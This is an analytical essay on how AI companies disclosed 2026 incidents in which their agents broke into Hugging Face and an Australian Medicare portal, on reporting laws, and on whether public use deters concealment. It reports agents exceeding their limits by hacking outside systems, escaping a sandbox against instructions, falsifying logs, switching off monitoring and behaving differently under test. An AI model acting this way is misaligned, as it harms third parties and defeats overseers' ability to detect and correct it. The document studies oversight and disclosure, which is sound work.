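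Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the breach using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament on November 23 at a senator's request. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. The agency checked that inbox once a day and opened the email on September 11. It confirmed the vulnerability on September 15 and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19, and the government told the public on September 24.

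| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 55 |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 29 |
| Email to public announcement | 14 |
| Total | 98 |

The longest delay was a failure of detection, not concealment. The 29-day delay is harder to defend. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Sam Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

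The Australian government was not in a hurry to publish either. On September 18 a ministerial adviser worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Garrett McDonald, the agency's security chief, replied by text that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A victim has good reasons to keep quiet until it has fixed a security flaw, but the agency had already taken the portal offline by then.

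The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, and reported that the information consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". He also confirmed that the agent's visits to three other Australian sites were normal and involved only public information.

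Hugging Face had evidence that would have made silence risky for OpenAI, but as far as we know, the Australian agency had none. If OpenAI had deleted its record of August 12, the breach might never have become public. OpenAI did tell the agency, so a company will sometimes report a failure that its victim has missed. But by then OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face and was looking for similar cases. A company without such a scandal might not have searched its old records.

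### First witnesses

The table sorts these incidents, and several others from 2026, by the first known witness. A company's own staff could nearly always have looked first, so "press" means that reporters gave the earliest public account and there is no evidence that anyone outside the company noticed earlier.

| First known witness | Incident | When it happened | Who first told the public | Delay |
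|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, July 16 | 3 days, and 8 until OpenAI named its agents |
| Company | OpenAI agent opened files on the Medicare portal | June 18 | Australian government, September 24 | 98 days |
| Company | Anthropic's tests led to breaches of three organisations | From April | Anthropic, July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
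| Company | OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot | September 20 | OpenAI, by September 25 | 5 days at most |
| Company | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests | September | Wall Street Journal, September 28 | Unknown |
| Outside evaluator | Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to send a file to a server in Beijing | Unknown | Cohere, October | Unknown |
| Press | Incident in a Google test | May | Press report, September, which Google then confirmed | 3 to 5 months |

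Hugging Face is the only victim in the table that detected the intrusion on its own and told the public. It is a technology company with security staff and automated monitoring. Services Australia also has security staff, but the portal was an old system that held nothing sensitive. A small clinic or a charity would probably be worse than either at noticing an intrusion.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of case, because OpenAI's tests caught the fault before release. OpenAI found that the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given, and held it back. No user will ever see that fault in the product. The public still heard of it from a newspaper citing unnamed sources, and has little basis for judging how serious it was.

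The Qwen3.8 incident is the only one of these that an outside evaluator reported first. Cohere, a Canadian company, reported that Alibaba's model had tried to upload the file during a test in a closed environment, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Cohere develops rival models, which is a reason for some caution. AI companies have also disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters story.

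California alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes in the September 20 incident, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state also alleges that nothing stopped the training run automatically, and that it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

### The incidents missing from the table

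The table can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed. The best clue to their number comes from California's lawsuit, in which the state says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to International Business Times UK, the complaint also counts 27 such incidents that OpenAI had made public by November 16. If both numbers are right, the public had heard of about one in three.

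Neither number is a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Some of the 50 or more undisclosed incidents may be trivial, such as an agent looking up a web page it should not have. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI published the 27 most serious incidents or the 27 that other organisations already knew about. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents only in general terms.

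OpenAI denies that it is secretive. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He has a point, since OpenAI has published a technical report, faced consequences for doing so, and keeps a month-by-month log of third parties affected by its misaligned models. The table contains more incidents from OpenAI than from any other company, but this may mean only that OpenAI looked harder or faced more questions. A company that has logged no incidents may have been careful or lucky, or may not have disclosed them.

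The log also depends on the company noticing the incident. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it uses internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The agents in the July attack tried to alter their own logs, and METR found that part of their activity had gone unrecorded. If an agent erases its traces and the target has no monitoring of its own, there is no witness and no record to subpoena.

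Even officials demanding answers have trouble describing events inside a laboratory. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, an announcement by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office on behalf of 15 states, describes the model behind the attack as one that OpenAI "released" in July. The model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

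### What the law requires companies to report

OpenAI adopted its own reporting scheme on September 16. According to a government staffer's summary of the press coverage, OpenAI promises to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) suggests that the Slow Track is why the first six reports left out the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for five weeks. The scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which track each incident goes on.

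California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers of the most capable models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines such an incident as one of the following:

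- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

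Nobody died or was injured in the incidents at Hugging Face and Services Australia, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so SB 53 could have required OpenAI to report them only on the grounds of deception. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify their logs during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking rather than deceit, so a regulator could argue that the law applied. That argument is much harder to make for the Medicare breach, and OpenAI was probably free under SB 53 to tell nobody about it. California's lawsuit in November relied on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

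SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This part of the law comes closest to covering models without public users. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the public won't read them. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents that developers report.

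New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state after they determine that one has occurred. The final version closely follows California's law, so it is likely to miss the same kinds of cases.

Even if the California and New York laws had covered the Medicare breach, their shorter deadlines would not have helped much. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, so it would have had to report it by about August 27 in California and August 15 in New York, instead of September 10. But the deadlines run from when the company finds out, so they could not have shortened the 55 days before that. Illinois will add audits from 2028. An auditor who can search a developer's logs might find a breach sooner, or find incidents the developer had judged too minor to report, but this will depend on what the auditor is allowed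 to see.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. The code of practice that accompanies the act allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that these rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI describes this one as a prototype. The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is now on sale, so the rules may cover it.

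Under California's law, developers report incidents to a state office, and under Europe's they report to the authorities. Neither law's incident rule requires developers to tell the organisation their agent broke into. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach only in California, Services Australia would have had to rely on someone there to pass on the news.

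## Does public visibility check the concealment of frontier risks?

*Frontier risk* is the risk of severe harm from the most capable AI systems, for example through cyberattack, weapons development or loss of control. ChatGPT's users saw nothing of the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare, but they may still have influenced what OpenAI disclosed. A company whose chatbot keeps embarrassing it in public may get used to admitting faults, including faults in its laboratory. The full argument has four premises:

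1. Dangerous tendencies of frontier systems show up in the products that the public uses.
2. Users recognise these tendencies.
3. Exposure forces the company to give a truthful account.
4. The prospect of exposure makes companies candid even about what users cannot see.

If all four claims were true, public use of chatbots would keep companies honest about their most dangerous systems. The argument combines claims from several people, none of whom defends all of it.

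### The case for releasing models step by step

OpenAI calls its policy *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger systems and learning from how people use each one. It explained its reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from about March 2025. If AI were going to leap from toy problems to changing the world, developers could only practise for that moment and treat current systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did when it first held back its GPT-2 model. OpenAI now expects gradual progress, in which people learn from each system how to make the next one safe. On that view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" and also gives the public time to adapt.

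Sam Altman was still making this case on November 18, 2026, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. He said that the break-ins by OpenAI's agents were lessons in a learning process and that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), which relays the newspaper's report in Chinese. Kevin Scott of Microsoft had defended the release of Bing's chatbot in similar terms.

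Both men were talking about learning rather than honesty, but when a company learns about a fault from public use, the public can learn about it too. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) list what outsiders gain from a release: user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. They add that companies often respond to visible problems with meaningful improvements. Their paper criticises how little outsiders know about AI companies' internal systems, so they had no reason to exaggerate what public scrutiny achieves.

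Public use can also reveal something about internal systems, because companies train public and internal models with similar methods. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that outsiders can infer what safety training an internal model probably had if they know it belongs to the same family as a public one. Quirks can spread between models too. A reward meant for one ChatGPT personality apparently spread the habit of mentioning goblins to other styles and to a later model. If a public chatbot cheats on customers' tasks, the version that the company's staff use may well cheat too.

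This inference is much stronger when something goes wrong in public than when nothing does. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's training methods produce a dangerous tendency, and that such a tendency would show itself in the public product within a year only 10% of the time. If the year passes quietly, the chance that the tendency exists falls only to about 18%:

0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

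If the tendency would show up 90% of the time, the same quiet year would cut the chance to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but the case for relying on public use depends heavily on how often the tendency would actually show up.

Even a visible quirk can mislead, because a quirk that appears in several companies' models may come from their training data rather than a shared fault. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, an essay from about 2024, describes personas like Sydney appearing in other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, and attributes this to the many articles and posts about Sydney in the models' training data. OpenAI also cautions that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

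Some of the lessons learned from release come from harm to real people. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Altman's argument in October 2026 that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Soon after OpenAI published its statement of principles, Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, objected that the statement subtly tips OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, someone would have to prove the danger, and the company holds most of the evidence.

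### Which dangers reach the public product

AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and some are never released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, collected the public evidence of this. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and kept a speech tool called Voice Engine in-house for over a year. Stix and colleagues admitted that this evidence was thin. They predicted that companies would release less as competition grew, since a model that can do AI research is worth more to its owner if rivals can't buy it.

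There is now more evidence about internal deployment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), also from Apollo, reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents were putting in 5.7 workdays for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues write that the year's loss-of-control incidents all originated in internal deployment. They use the term broadly, to include the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test that OpenAI would class as research. On either definition, the public was not using the systems involved.

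OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. If the reviews work, the models with the worst tendencies will be the least likely to reach the public. That is a good outcome, but it makes the public product a poor place to look for those tendencies.

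OpenAI's examples of iterative deployment have also shifted to internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that got around restrictions in ways OpenAI's tests had not anticipated. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". This is a good argument for trying a model on a small group first, but the group was OpenAI's own staff, so the example does not show that public release is necessary or that the public learns from it.

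Even when customers and staff use closely related models, the staff's version can cause trouble in more ways. Kwon and Casper note that an external chatbot can't run code on the company's servers or modify its production systems, whereas an internal research system might do both. Companies also use "helpful-only" versions internally, trained to comply with any request. The July attack came mainly from what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* calls an "internal-only research model", running with reduced safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI now sells, also took part, but customers using it in ChatGPT, with that product's software and system prompt, would have had little chance of seeing the same behaviour.

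Developers also block the most dangerous abilities in public versions, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. OpenAI has written that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit the model to trusted users, or release only tools and technologies that the model had developed. Under that plan, the public would be able to observe less of a model as its risks grew.

Some worrying tendencies appear in public. Bing threatened people, and ChatGPT encouraged some to stop taking their medication. Customers who run their own agents will probably see milder versions of what happened inside OpenAI. But the dangerous tendencies related to cyberattacks and loss of control mostly don't show up in public products. This conclusion is based on the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's own measurements and Fable 5's classifiers. That evidence comes from only a few companies, mainly the one that has published the most.

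### Whether users know a warning when they see one

A dangerous tendency did leave a public trace in one of the failures OpenAI described. The long-running model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its improvement to the contest's GitHub page.

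OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. One of these came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. In its account, OpenAI does not suggest that any contestant realised the submission came from an escape. They had no reason to, because they saw a clever piece of engineering that worked. In the formula for published cases, *r* was zero for these contestants, even though they could read every line of the code.

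Users are much better at recognising crude failures. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler* recounts that when Grok began praising Hitler in July 2025, X users in Poland noticed before xAI's staff did. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, calls one chapter of its account "a warning shot". Others had already used the phrase about Sydney, as in the post *Bing’s threats are a warning shot*. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) similarly argues that Grok's misbehaviour hints at a deeper problem that will become much more serious as AI systems grow smarter.

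Anyone can see that a chatbot has threatened a user, but whether this is a sign of future danger depends on what one already believes about AI. That is why *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so a sceptic can always call it a minor bug. The essay compares Microsoft's chatbot Sydney to a small child who threatens to kill you, which is funny because the child can't do it. Microsoft patched Sydney, people made jokes and songs about it, and each later appearance of a similar persona seemed less alarming.

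The essay is persuasive about Sydney, but its conclusion that there will be no warning shots is too sweeping. After the July attack, OpenAI rewrote its safety rules and paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. The essay's author could reply that Hugging Face was a real victim, so the attack doesn't count as a warning. Either way, OpenAI changed its policy because of a break-in at another company, which no chatbot user had seen.

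There is less evidence that public chatbot failures changed policy on frontier risk. Regulators responded to the Grok images of January 2026 within days, but they acted against the images, not frontier risk. California's governor signed SB 53 less than three months after Grok's antisemitic posts, which may have helped the bill, though the dates alone can't show it. Some lawmakers also assume that danger begins with release. Kwon and Casper found that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, had no means of enforcement against systems that a company uses only internally.

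Specialists may also miss subtler tendencies. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Their paper argues for stronger oversight and selects its examples to support that case, but this one bears directly on users, who have no tests at all. The premise that users recognise dangerous tendencies is well supported for threats, slurs and other faults that anyone can read. It is conjecture for a capable system that hides what it is doing, and the little evidence available points the other way.

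### What exposure forces a company to admit

Companies have usually admitted chatbot failures that many users had seen, but some explained the cause at length and others hardly at all. Frontier incidents are a harder test of public visibility, because outsiders usually have less evidence with which to challenge the company's account.

The Hugging Face attack is the best test so far. Fortune (2026) reported that two days after OpenAI admitted its models were responsible, Brockman dodged journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. Executives at other AI companies were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it about a month later.

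Exposure seems to have produced a fairly truthful account here, since the report was detailed and Brockman's reluctance was reasonable if OpenAI did not yet know what had happened. But the pressure came from rival companies and from a victim with its own records, which are much stronger evidence than a few screenshots. Nobody outside OpenAI had such records of the Medicare breach.

Public exposure forces companies to admit that an event happened, and sometimes to disclose much more when outsiders have good records. The evidence is quite strong for chatbots, because the report of each failure can be compared with what users saw. For frontier incidents, it rests on one well-documented case. Most of the cases contradict the stronger claim that exposure forces companies to give a full account of an event's cause, its extent and what they knew beforehand.

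### Volkswagen's invisible exhaust

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a useful test, outside AI, of the premise that the prospect of exposure makes companies candid about what users can't see. Volkswagen sold millions of these cars to people who used them every day and could complain loudly about anything that annoyed them. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only during the test. In normal driving, they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

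Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* explains that the software recognised a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. Drivers could not notice this, since their cars ran well and nobody can judge the nitrogen oxides in exhaust by looking at it.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, in ordinary driving. One Volkswagen emitted nitrogen oxide at 15 to 35 times the American limit, and the other at 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today (2015). Regulators' routine checks had shown no problem. The questions raised by this 2014 research led to the discovery of the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean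 Air Act violations*. The EPA formally accused Volkswagen on September 18, 2015. The company faced a recall of 11 million cars, and its chief executive resigned within days, as Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* reports.

More drivers would not have helped expose the fault. With 11 million cars on the road, *N* was already enormous, and the fault was present on nearly every journey, but *r* was zero. A few engineers with the right instrument needed only two cars, because a result at least five times over the limit is too large to explain by chance.

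A simple calculation shows why millions of customers did not make Volkswagen candid. Let *D* be the cost to a company of disclosing a fault now, *L* its loss if the fault comes out after the company has hidden it, and *q* the chance that it does come out. A company that cares only about money will disclose the fault if

*q* × *L* > *D*

If a fault has a 90% chance of coming out, hiding it has a larger expected loss than disclosing it once the loss from exposure (*L*) is more than about 1.1 times the loss from disclosure (*D*). If the chance is 5%, *L* has to be more than 20 times *D*. Customers raise the chance of exposure (*q*) for faults they can perceive. They may also raise *L* for hidden faults, since a famous brand has more to lose. But Volkswagen's loss was huge, and the company had still hidden its emissions-cheating software, presumably because it thought *q* was small.

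The comparison with AI holds in two ways. Users of both products can easily notice some faults but not others, and either product can behave better during a test than afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues write that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

The comparison with Volkswagen fails in other respects. Volkswagen installed its test-detecting software on purpose, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it, so the developer can be the one who is fooled. Customers also read the text that chatbots produce, which gives the public more evidence about them than drivers had about exhaust fumes. But outsiders could buy or borrow a Volkswagen and measure its emissions, which they can't do with a company's internal model. Volkswagen is also a single case that we know about because somebody caught it.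 It shows that a large public doesn't guarantee candour about hidden faults, but not how often companies hide them.

#### Companies that volunteer bad news

AI companies do sometimes disclose unflattering things that no user could have found. Pistillo and colleagues took most of their figures from the companies themselves. Anthropic, for instance, has reported that its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people review about 50 of them. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed failures of its long-running model, several weeks after it had fixed the worst of them and restored access. That same day, its staff found the Hugging Face credentials that led to a much worse disclosure.

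These examples don't show that companies disclosed information because chatbot users had made them expect exposure. Other motives are easier to see. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reported that its models had breached real systems, according to Axios, so one company's disclosure seems to have prompted another's. In November OpenAI promised in an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, to publish its progress on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although rivals could learn from the figures. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes the essay. OpenAI wants shared limits on how capable AI becomes, and publishing its own figures helps it argue for them.

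Public embarrassment can also lead a company to disclose less. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that reveals how little its staff supervise internal models could attract scrutiny from the public or regulators. They recommend high-level summaries for the public and fuller reports for trusted outsiders, but concede that this can't fully remove the risk to a developer's reputation. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has shown that small public scandals have made any AI company disclose less about its frontier models, or that they make companies more open.

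The premise about candour is therefore conjecture. Altman gave a reason to doubt it at the DealBook Summit, when an interviewer asked whether Anthropic's practices were safe. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he replied, according to TheWrap. OpenAI's staff can use Claude as much as they like, and they understand such systems better than almost anyone. If they can't tell from Anthropic's public products and voluntary reports whether its development is safe, ordinary users are unlikely to find out.

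Outside testing, which caught Volkswagen, has begun on internal AI systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that trial assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest independent reviews of internal AI use are feasible and valuable, though the trials were limited in scope. In one project that Charnock and colleagues describe, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Rein needed Anthropic's permission to do this, whereas the researchers in West Virginia could test a car without asking Volkswagen.
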